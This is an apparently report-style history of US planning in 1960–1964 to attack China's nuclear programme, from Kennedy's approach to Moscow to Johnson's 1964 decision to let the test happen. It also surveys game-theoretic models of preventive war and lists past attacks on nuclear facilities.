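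## American deliberations over striking China's nuclear programme, 1960–1964

Kennedy and Johnson could consider attacking China before it had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, an option Eisenhower no longer had against the Soviet Union after 1953. Most of the practical obstacles to preventive war in the 1940s were gone. By 1960 the United States had thousands of warheads, some of them on Taiwan, and that August it got its first satellite photographs of China. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified papers and found that the government had done more planning for an attack than former officials had admitted, and that officials had argued at length about whether a Chinese bomb was dangerous enough to justify one.

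### Soviet aid to China

Mao Zedong authorised a Chinese bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. In April 1956 he told the Politburo that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

The Soviet Union offered to help China's nuclear programme, so China did not have to start it by stealing secrets. Moscow supplied a research reactor, helped with plans for a plutonium production complex and promised a sample atomic bomb. In 1958 China began building a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium, and a plant at Baotou to make one of the uranium compounds used in enrichment. In June 1959 the aid agreement began to break down as the two Communist parties quarrelled. According to Burr and Richelson, the Soviets stopped helping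 before delivering the sample bomb or any of the key components for the plutonium complex. The plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan in the north-west, was still unfinished when China tested its first bomb.

Soviet officials gave contradictory accounts of how much they had helped. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Kennedy in October 1963 that the Soviet Union "did not give anything to the Chinese". A year later Premier Nikita Khrushchev and his deputy told foreign visitors that they had given China the information and materials it needed for a test, and that the Chinese were behind schedule. Gromyko was discussing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and had reason to deny the aid, while Khrushchev had reason to belittle Mao's scientists. The Soviets probably gave some help, but less than Khrushchev claimed. China started work at Lanzhou while it was still receiving aid, but the plant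 did not produce satisfactory weapons-grade uranium until January 1964, four and a half years after the agreement began to collapse.

The spies at Los Alamos could give Moscow a bomb design but no reactor, and the Soviet programme was waiting mainly for plutonium. An ally can openly send reactors, machinery and engineers, which shorten the slowest steps. It can also stop sending them, whereas nobody could take back what Fuchs had delivered. China needed almost ten years from Mao's decision to its first test, against four for the Soviet crash programme, but this is weak evidence of the value of aid because China started with much less industry and fewer physicists.

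Aid is also easier than theft for a third country to detect. American intelligence knew by late 1960 that Moscow had cut off its aid to China, though not how much it had given. By contrast, Washington learned only after the first Soviet test that the Soviets had stolen its bomb design. Because American officials knew that Moscow had been China's supplier, they could try to enlist it against China, and they spent much of 1963 doing so.

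Fuchs may also have contributed to the Chinese programme. Britain released him from prison in June 1959 and he moved to East Germany. In their 2009 book *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, claim that he soon afterwards explained the Nagasaki bomb to Qian Sanqiang, a leading Chinese nuclear physicist. The claim is contested, and even if it is true, Fuchs probably saved China little time. His knowledge of weapons work was nine years old, and the Soviets, who had promised China a sample bomb, had been building implosion bombs since 1949. Chinese designers still had to do their own experiments, and did not run a full-scale non-nuclear test until June 1964.

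### What the cameras found

President John F. Kennedy knew very little about the Chinese programme when he took office in January 1961. China announced nothing, and its officials referred to the plants by code names. The CIA relied mainly on U-2 spy planes and CORONA satellites. Pilots from the Nationalist government on Taiwan flew the American U-2s over the mainland, but infrequently because of the risk. The CORONA satellites had flown only two successful missions before December 1960, but flew twenty-four between January 1961 and June 1963.

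In March 1963 a U-2 photographed the plant at Baotou. It had elaborate security and looked like a French plutonium reactor, so analysts concluded that it produced plutonium. They already expected China to use plutonium, because every earlier nuclear power had used it in its first test and because a bomb needs less of it than of uranium-235. They also knew about the plant at Lanzhou, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that its building had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence service on Taiwan thought that Lanzhou was already operating in 1963, but apparently nobody in Washington believed the report.

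Both American judgements were wrong. Baotou had no plutonium reactor, and Lanzhou was months away from producing uranium for a bomb. The planners therefore misjudged which plant mattered most when they drew up their attacks.

### Kennedy's alarm and the approach to Moscow

The new Kennedy administration worried more about Cuba, Laos and Berlin than about China. But Walt Rostow, an adviser, recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". State Department officials expected the harm to be mostly political, with frightened Asian governments moving closer to Beijing. In September 1961 one of these officials, George McGhee, proposed helping India to test a bomb before China did. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, refused, writing that spreading nuclear weapons "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no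 exit".

Kennedy became more insistent in 1963. On 10 January his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless Beijing gave up its programme. On 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban he was negotiating with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to him the next day that the United States and the Soviet Union together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

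Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense who had led the team that wrote NSC-68, asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept a test ban. Their reply of 29 April, published in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), listed options from diplomatic pressure and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed for the Chiefs and usually favoured bombing, called overt force "unrealistic". The Chiefs thought that China might sign a treaty under coercion and then break it, and that it might well retaliate if the United States acted alone. They also thought that Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in quickly, but they doubted that Moscow would cooperate.

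Civilian officials kept trying to win Moscow over. In May, Bundy suggested a private exchange of views on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would discuss only the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO missile fleet in which West Germany would have a share. Kennedy was willing to consider trading the plan away, but Rusk objected that the allies were too involved. At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet help the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities".

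Harriman went to Moscow in July to conclude the test ban. On 15 July Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme himself "or accept U.S. action aimed in this direction". This is the clearest evidence that Kennedy wanted more than talk. Khrushchev refused to discuss it, saying that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since whoever lacked the weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), he would not even admit to being worried. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that he had used the spread of nuclear weapons to "hammer away at China", and that Khrushchev and Gromyko had brushed the subject off several times.

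Despite Moscow's refusal, Thomas Hughes, the head of State Department intelligence, concluded in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that September that the Soviet leadership was "clearly against" a Chinese bomb (Hughes 1963). But a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and Khrushchev could hardly plot with Washington against another Communist state while claiming to lead the Communist world. A leak about talks with Washington would have supported Mao's accusations against the Soviets.

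Beijing had already guessed Washington's aim. On 22 July, while Harriman was still in Moscow, China's official news agency accused the United States of exploiting the Sino-Soviet quarrel to keep China from becoming a nuclear power, according to a report carried by the New Zealand Press Association.

### Commandos and bombers

After Moscow's refusal, the administration studied what it could do without the Soviets. On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, a Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan for a non-nuclear attack that would do the most damage to the Chinese programme and delay it longest. The next day Kennedy spoke publicly of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to take steps to make it less likely.

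Taiwan offered a way to act without American bombers. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and security chief, met the CIA in Washington to discuss airborne raids on China's nuclear plants. He asked McGeorge Bundy for transport and technical help. Bundy replied that the United States was very interested in anything that would delay China's nuclear growth, but that such measures needed careful study and must not start a major war or push Beijing back towards Moscow.

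Kennedy was more doubtful when he met Chiang on 11 September. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had called the operation feasible the day before. Kennedy wanted no more operations like the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, which he said had been based more on hope than on realistic appraisal. Chiang and McCone still agreed to set up a joint planning group on the nuclear sites. That autumn a Nationalist pilot tried and failed to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor was running. The planners regarded a running reactor as off limits to attack.

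The Joint Chiefs worked on plans for both an air attack and unconventional warfare. On 4 November 1963 their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, found a draft air plan unsatisfactory. On 18 November, four days before Kennedy was assassinated, he circulated a paper on preventing or delaying the Chinese bomb, under the heading "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". In mid-December the Chiefs finished a plan for a non-nuclear air attack, which has never come to light. The attack needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. William Bundy doubted that any of the options was "really feasible", and his superior passed the problem to the CIA.

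The plans against China were further advanced than any the Truman administration is known to have drawn up against Soviet atomic plants. The planners had specific targets, photographs and a willing ally. But the officers who would have carried out the air attack thought it would take a large force, and nobody had yet written down what the United States would gain from it.

### Robert Johnson's case against an attack

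Robert Johnson (no relation to President Lyndon Johnson), an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, did so. He began with the consequences of a Chinese bomb and had drafted more than 200 pages by June 1963. In October he circulated a version half as long, with broad agreement from officials at the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not, for the indefinite future, "alter the real relations of power among the major states".

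Robert Johnson's argument rested on the military imbalance between the two countries. American forces could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States. He therefore thought China was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless someone seriously attacked the mainland, and would want them mainly to deter such an attack. He expected some political harm, since China's neighbours might lose confidence in American protection, but thought the United States could limit this by reassuring them, keeping enough conventional forces in Asia and reacting quietly to the test. His reasoning weakened the case for preventive war because it implied that a later nuclear war was unlikely whether or not the United States attacked, so even an attack with fairly few drawbacks would bring little benefit.

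Rusk liked the study. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told McGeorge Bundy that if Beijing was going to stay cautious, there was less reason to attack. Rostow then had Robert Johnson examine the option of attacking.

The result, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (Johnson 1964), is dated 14 April 1964. Burr and Richelson also published a critique of it by George Rathjens, an official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. From his summary, historians have drawn four methods of attack that Robert Johnson considered:

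| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack without nuclear weapons | Complete destruction would take too many flights |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the bombers, and nobody would believe that Washington had not helped |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | The United States had no such agents |
| Commandos dropped from Taiwan, about 100 men | They could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

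Robert Johnson saw advantages in a successful strike. India would lose its most pressing reason to build a bomb, Japan might not build one, and China would not gain the prestige and protection of having one. He also raised four objections.

The United States might not know all the targets. In April 1964 it had identified only the supposed reactor at Baotou and the "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou, and Robert Johnson thought two other areas might well contain plutonium facilities. Even complete photographic coverage would leave doubt, because reactors of that size were hard to spot. If an attack missed a site and China went on to test a bomb, the United States would have suffered all the political damage of attacking without stopping the programme.

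Even a successful attack would put the plants out of operation for only "perhaps four to five" years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, when the Chinese would probably be building underground behind stronger air defences. A longer delay would require destroying the laboratories and probably killing the scientists and engineers. But the United States could not identify the laboratories from photographs, and killing the staff would be even harder to justify.

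Robert Johnson did not explain how he arrived at his estimate of four to five years. It is plausible, because China took between five and six years from starting construction at Lanzhou to producing its first usable uranium, and would have rebuilt with more experience. But it is the upper end of what he expected, and it assumes that the attackers would have hit the key plants.

China might also retaliate. Robert Johnson thought a nuclear reply to a non-nuclear attack extremely unlikely, even once China had a few bombs. He worried more about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which would force Washington either to widen the war or to let an ally take the damage. He doubted that the Soviet Union would respond to a limited strike with force, but saw no chance that it would promise in advance not to.

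The political consequences worried him most. The US government was telling Asian countries that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, so it could hardly go to war over one. Beijing would portray the attack as an attempt by a white power to keep non-white nations in permanent military inferiority. He considered whether arms control treaties could provide a legal case, but France would not sign them, and no likely treaty would authorise one country to bomb another. By the time the treaties existed, the world would probably accept China as a nuclear power, as it had accepted France.

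This left the United States without a good moment to strike. Militarily, sooner was better, because once China had bombs the attackers would have to destroy its airfields and missiles too. Politically, the United States would have no acceptable pretext unless China first attacked a neighbour, which Robert Johnson thought unlikely. He preferred covert action to bombing if the United States could dissociate itself from it, but he wanted to reserve even that for a response to Chinese aggression. He thought commandos might briefly overwhelm the guards and damage key equipment before the defenders killed them, but he was not sure such a raid was feasible.

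### Objections to his view

In April 1964 McGeorge Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Robert Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much", because a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences than it suggested. Earlier that year Bundy had written "I'm for this" on a memorandum about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson read the note as "I'm for it", and point out that he may have meant an attack or only further study of one. Rusk made sure that the new president saw the other view by sending him a short summary on 1 May, which called military action undesirable except perhaps as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

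Rathjens made the most direct criticism, though only in December 1964, after China had tested a bomb. He argued that Robert Johnson should have compared what each country stood to lose, not how powerful each was. The United States could destroy far more of China than China could of the United States, but losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt America more. A small Chinese force might therefore deter Washington more than the balance of power would suggest. Rathjens also thought that Johnson had underestimated how much an attack would discourage other countries that wanted a bomb. He wrote for a presidential committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, led by Roswell Gilpatric, the former deputy secretary of defense. Gilpatric was interested in rolling back the Chinese programme, but other members opposed it and the final report left it out.

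Rathjens's first point is good, but it applies to a China with missiles that could reach America, which was still a long way off. In October 1964 a Pentagon office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China would put perhaps 100 million American lives at risk. China first fired a missile over an intercontinental distance in May 1980. Delaying China's programme by four or five years in the 1960s would have done little to reduce that danger.

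Rathjens has the stronger case on the spread of nuclear weapons, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 partly because of the Chinese bomb. Robert Johnson was right about China itself. On the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and Burr and Richelson judge that the forecasts of Chinese caution proved far more accurate than the fears of Kennedy and Bundy.

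### The decision of September 1964

In August 1964 CORONA photographs showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur in western China. CIA analysts recognised a test site that could be ready in two months, but expected no test before the end of the year because they thought China had too little plutonium.

On 15 September Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, met for lunch at the State Department. Bundy wrote in a memorandum that they preferred to let China test rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If the United States were in "military hostilities" with China, they would consider attacking the nuclear facilities. They also saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow, from a warning against tests to "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action", and agreed that Rusk should see Dobrynin soon. Lyndon Johnson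 approved the recommendations that day.

McCone (1964) wrote in his *Memorandum for the Record* that he had argued at the lunch for a U-2 flight over Lop Nur. Three days earlier, Rusk had opposed the flight on the grounds that the political consequences of losing the plane outweighed the benefits, according to a note in the State Department's collection *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The president approved a flight from Takhli, an air base in Thailand. The government's hesitation to risk one spy plane over China suggests that it was unwilling to send bombers.

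Ten days later Bundy again asked Dobrynin for a private and serious talk. Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. This settled the matter, since Lyndon Johnson had already ruled out acting alone. Johnson was also running for re-election on a peace platform against Barry Goldwater, a senator with a reputation for belligerence, and wanted to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. The election cannot fully explain the decision, because he approved the approach to Moscow during the campaign. When Richard Helms, a senior CIA officer, raised the idea of action against the nuclear plants that September, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

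The administration chose to lessen the test's effect by predicting it publicly. On 29 September the State Department announced that China might soon explode a bomb and that the United States had already allowed for this in its defence planning.

### The test and the wrong metal

China exploded its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur on 16 October 1964. American aircraft collected the debris, and four days later Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a surprised cabinet that the bomb had used uranium-235. The Chinese had combined uranium with implosion, which no country had done in a first test. In November, State Department intelligence still could not explain where the uranium had come from.

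| When | American forecast of the first Chinese test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| February 1961, Air Force | Possibly late 1961 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, probably later, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, otherwise later in 1964 or in 1965 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| Mid-September 1964, McCone | Within sixty days |
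| 15 October 1964 | Possibly at any time, probably within six to eight months |

These forecasts were much better than those of 1949, and the July 1963 estimate included the right year. But the analysts based them on a plutonium reactor that did not exist. Albert and Richard Latter, two physicists who advised the government, told the CIA that its analysts were wrong to assume China would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, predicted an early test because he doubted that the Chinese would build a test tower unless they meant to use it.

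The error would have mattered a great deal if Kennedy or Lyndon Johnson had ordered an attack. A commando raid on Baotou alone, which Robert Johnson thought conceivable, would have wrecked a plant that made uranium compounds and left Lanzhou running. A research institute near Beijing was another source of uranium hexafluoride, the gas Lanzhou enriched, and produced ten tonnes of it. That gas contained nearly 50 kg of uranium-235, so China could have lost more than half of the uranium-235 in processing and still had enough for a bomb.

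An air attack that included Lanzhou would have done far more, but it would have had to come by the spring of 1964 to stop the first test. China made the first nuclear components for the bomb at Jiuquan that April, the month Robert Johnson finished his study, and assembled the test device on 19 August. When the president's advisers met on 15 September, bombing Baotou and Lanzhou could have prevented later bombs but probably not the first. Washington believed that it had until the following year to stop the test.

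### How serious Kennedy was

The historian Gordon Chang first documented in 1988 that Kennedy and his advisers had considered using force against the Chinese plants, and portrayed the president as militant about it. In a book that year, McGeorge Bundy dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The historian Lawrence Freedman has also doubted that Kennedy meant to attack. Burr and Richelson side with Chang because the papers since released include orders for contingency plans and talks with Taiwan about raids.

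Bundy's claim that there was no serious planning is hard to defend, especially since he himself had passed on Kennedy's instructions to the CIA, raised China twice with Dobrynin and discussed sabotage with Chiang Ching-kuo. His remark about intent is harder to refute, because general staffs plan for many wars that no president wants. Foster recalled in 1964 that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending an anonymous aeroplane to take out the Chinese facilities, and that Kennedy was willing to give up the multilateral force to win Soviet help. But thinking out loud doesn't show that Kennedy had decided to strike, and Foster himself was enthusiastic about the idea.

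Kennedy seems to have been serious about acting with Moscow, since he sent Harriman to ask for Soviet cooperation and was ready to make concessions to get it. The evidence that he would have acted alone is much weaker. He questioned whether the commandos could reach their targets, and he died before the Chiefs finished their air plan. He never read Robert Johnson's work, so we don't know whether it would have changed his mind, as it may have changed others'.

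Kennedy's case still weakens the idea that American presidents regarded preventive attack as unthinkable. In 1950 Truman had publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. In 1963 Kennedy asked the Soviet government to help him carry out, or at least tolerate, an attack on China, which was not about to attack anyone. He had in mind a small strike on a few buildings, and neither he nor Johnson ever seriously considered conquering China. A strike that limited was easier to contemplate, but China would probably have rebuilt afterward.

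### The Soviet threats of 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union itself raised the idea of attacking China's nuclear programme, which it had refused to discuss with Harriman in 1963. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river that March, and further clashes followed along the border. In August the Soviet Union threatened action against the programme, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on the Chinese nuclear sites. Historians still do not know whether Moscow meant it or wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating, which Beijing agreed to do that autumn. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that President Richard Nixon seriously considered giving tacit support to a Soviet attack, but Nixon soon used the quarrel to improve relations with China. By 1969 China had tested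 a hydrogen bomb and could probably have hidden some weapons from a first strike, so an attack would have been much more dangerous than in 1963.

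## Models of preventive war and the record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Truman refused to attack the Soviet Union and Lyndon Johnson refused to attack China, so a theory of preventive war has to explain why states hold back as well as why they fight. Political scientists have studied both questions using mathematical models and the record of attacks on nuclear programmes.

### The commitment problem

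Most of the models build on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which begins with the puzzle of why rational states fight when war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

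Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. They may know more than the other side about their own strength or resolve, and have a motive to exaggerate it. Or a deal may exist that one side could not be trusted to keep. He called the second reason a commitment problem and argued that preventive war is an example.

In his model of preventive war, the rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets the whole stake from then on. Once the rising state is strong, it will demand as much as its opponent would give up without fighting. It may have promised earlier to ask for less, but nobody can enforce the promise. The most it can offer while it is still weak is the whole stake for as long as the weakness lasts. If that is not enough, the declining state does better to attack at once, which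 happens when

d × w2 − w1 > C × (1 − d)²

Here w1 is the rising state's chance of winning a war now and w2 its chance later. C is what a war would cost the declining state, and d, a number between 0 and 1, is how much that state values the next period compared with this one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each period is a year and the discount factor d is 0.9, so a state values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. If the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go from 42% to 50%, the declining state gains by attacking now as long as the war costs less than 0.3 years' worth of the whole stake. If that chance is about to rise only to 46%, the declining state does not gain by attacking even if the war costs nothing. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because a slow shift gives the rising state many more periods in which to make concessions. Powell (2006)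 argued that the same basic mechanism underlies the other commitment problems Fearon described, such as preemptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

In Fearon's model, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it does not expect an attack. Most of the Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union stressed the danger of a later war, and so made too little use of this argument. Robert Johnson thought China would be cautious with its bombs, but even a cautious China could have used them to win concessions in Asia. His case therefore also depended on his claim that a Chinese bomb would leave the real balance of power unchanged.

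The model also helps explain Truman's refusal to wage preventive war. Washington believed that the Soviet army could take Western Europe without atomic weapons, so it had reason to set both w1 and C high. Even with an atomic monopoly, it therefore had less to gain from fighting early than a comparison of stockpiles suggests.

Fearon suggested that a rising state might avoid preventive war by limiting its own new strength, so that nobody has reason to attack it. The Baruch Plan was roughly an attempt at this, but it asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs, so Moscow would have had to trust an American promise to give them up.

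Fearon's own example was 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. But he thought this fear had only made Berlin more willing to risk war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Like Levy, he did not think the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause war.

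### Hidden programmes and the time to strike

In Fearon's model, neither side chooses the shift in power, and both see it coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build weapons. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Japan and West Germany, which grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s. Neither chose to turn its wealth into a powerful military or a nuclear arsenal.

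If arming is a choice, a threat of attack can deter it. The threat is credible only if the leading state would lose more from the shift in power the weapons would bring than from a preventive war. Otherwise the rival can arm openly without being attacked. If the threat is credible and the leading state can see what the rival is doing, the rival does not arm and there is peace. War becomes likely when the shift would be large and the programme is easy to hide. The rival is then tempted to build the weapons in secret before it can be stopped, and the leading state, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist.

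Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that theft can speed up the shift in power and let a programme get closer to success than its visible industry would suggest. It also gives a reason to distrust simple counts of wars, because a successful threat leaves no programme and no attack for historians to record.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) let the leading state's knowledge change over time. A rival works on a bomb while the leading state gets imperfect glimpses of its progress. Unless they reach a deal, the leading state waits until the rival seems about to succeed and then attacks. It waits because war is costly and the programme may stall by itself. But when the programme advances and when the leading state finds out are both matters of chance. The rival may therefore succeed by surprise, or the leading state may attack a programme that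 was nowhere near a bomb, even though neither government has reasoned badly.

The Soviet test of 1949 was a surprise of this kind, since the CIA was still predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953. American policy towards China fits the model less well, because in September 1964 the president's advisers decided to let the expected Chinese test happen. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the advisers judged that a Chinese bomb would shift power by less than an attack would cost.

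In a later paper, Bas and Coe argued that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. The threat of immediate war can hold the proliferator to a late deal, but the deal also has to offer the proliferator more. A government that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one. The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea looks like a late deal, since William Perry, the American secretary of defense at the time, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war.

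Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* also reports that better intelligence, sabotage and a stronger ability to strike can discourage one country from seeking a bomb and encourage another to seek one.

Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate coming shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where everyone knows the future. Debs and Monteiro's result differs because it concerns hidden programmes, and a leader who suspects one has a reason to strike. A leader who knows about a programme but cannot tell how much it will matter has a reason to wait. Undetected theft of information mostly leaves a leader with this reason to wait, because the leader's estimates rest on visible progress.

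### What theft does to the value of a strike

None of these models includes theft, so the following illustration is this report's own, with invented numbers. Suppose a rival will have the bomb in T years, and that from then on it costs the leading state an amount L every year. A strike now has a probability p of success, and success postpones the bomb by D years. The discount factor d is again how much a year counts compared with the year before it. The gain from a strike is the chance of success multiplied by the discounted losses it avoids:

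Gain = p × L × d^T × (1 − d^D) / (1 − d)

Let p be 0.5, L be 1 and d be 0.9. The theft saves the rival two years, close to the middle of Holloway's estimate for the Soviet programme. The five-year delay is the upper end of Robert Johnson's estimate for China.

| Case | Years until the bomb (T) | Delay from a strike (D) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 | 5 | 1.09 |
| Theft, same delay | 4 | 5 | 1.34 |
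| Theft that also speeds rebuilding | 4 | 3 | 0.89 |

Theft has two opposite effects on the gain from a strike. If it brings the losses two years closer, avoiding them is worth about 23% more today. But if the rival can use the stolen material to rebuild faster, a strike delays it by fewer years. With these numbers, the effects cancel out when the delay, D, is about 3.8 years. Theft makes attacking more attractive if the delay is longer than that, and less attractive if it is shorter.

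The sign depends on D because bombs destroy buildings and machines but not the stolen information. How much that information speeds up rebuilding depends on what the rival has to rebuild. A stolen bomb design does little for a country that has lost its only reactor. Stolen reactor plans would help more, but by the time of the strike the rival's engineers would already have built a reactor and might no longer need the plans.

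The break-even delay also depends on how much the leader values the future. For a very patient leader, with d at 0.99, it is 4.9 years, so a theft that shortened the delay by little more than a month would make the strike less attractive than it was without the theft. With d at 0.8, it is 2.5 years. The chance of success matters too. If the theft left D at five years but let the rival hide or scatter its plants, so that p fell from 0.5 to about 0.4, the strike would be worth no more than before.

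The leader still has to compare the gain with the cost of the strike. At a cost of 1.2 in the same units, an attack is worthwhile only in the case of theft with an unchanged delay. At a cost of 2 the leader attacks in none of the three cases, and at 0.5 in all of them. So theft changes the decision only when the choice was already fairly close.

All this assumes that the leader knows about the theft. A leader who does not know will use T = 6 and D = 5, get 1.09, and decide as if nothing had been stolen. The theft can still affect the outcome, because a leader may reasonably wait. If a strike costs 1, striking now yields a net gain of 0.09, while planning to strike in year five, just before the expected bomb, yields about 0.50 because the cost comes later and counts for less. But if the rival has secretly saved two years, it has the bomb in year four, before the planned strike. Undetected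 theft therefore tends to prevent an attack, because the rival gets the bomb earlier than the leader expects. If the leader discovers the theft before then, the figures in the table apply again.

The formula assumes the leader can order the strike at once, and it includes retaliation only as part of the cost. It also makes waiting look better than it is, because a more advanced programme usually has more sites and more experienced engineers.

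### Which programmes states have attacked

In Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The main episodes he describes up to 2007 are these:

| Target | Attacker and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | The 1943 bombing cost a few months' production; saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
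| Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Iran, 1980 | Minor damage |
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Israel, 1981 | Reactor destroyed |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Varying damage to an unfinished plant |
| Several Iraqi sites | United States, 1991 | Heavy damage, but some sites survived, partly because Washington did not know of them |
| Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | United States, 1993 | Electromagnetic enrichment much reduced |
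| Iraqi weapons sites | United States and Britain, 1998 | Apparently only one plant relevant to the nuclear programme hit |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel, 2007 | Reactor heavily damaged; Syria bulldozed the remains |

Most of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Only the two Israeli raids were surprise attacks outside such a war, and each hit a single reactor on which the rest of the programme was thought to depend. The Soviet programme also depended on one reactor in 1948, but the Soviet army could have retaliated in a way that Iraq and Syria could not.

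Governments have considered attacks much more often than they have carried them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African enrichment plant. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. The Kahuta case is the nearest parallel to the Soviet one, because Pakistan had built the plant with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Fuhrmann does not discuss whether the theft affected India's thinking.

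In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) used a new data set covering 1941 to 2000 to test statistically when states attack nuclear facilities or seriously consider it. States were more likely to do so when they believed that the country building the bomb might use it or become aggressive in other ways. Expected retaliation and international condemnation did not reliably deter them, and Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states accept serious consequences when the threat seems great enough.

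Fuhrmann traces this sense of threat mainly to a history of violent conflict between the two countries and an authoritarian government in the country building the bomb. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973, and it bombed Iraq's reactor. It did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and had no diplomatic relations with Israel.

The finding about costs is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States did not attack China and North Korea partly because the costs would have been too high. The difference probably arises because the data set includes plans as well as attacks. A sense of threat explains which programmes worry a government enough for it to draw up plans, but costs may matter most later, when it decides whether to carry them out. Kennedy's officials got as far as planning against China in 1963,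 and their arguments were about the military and political costs.

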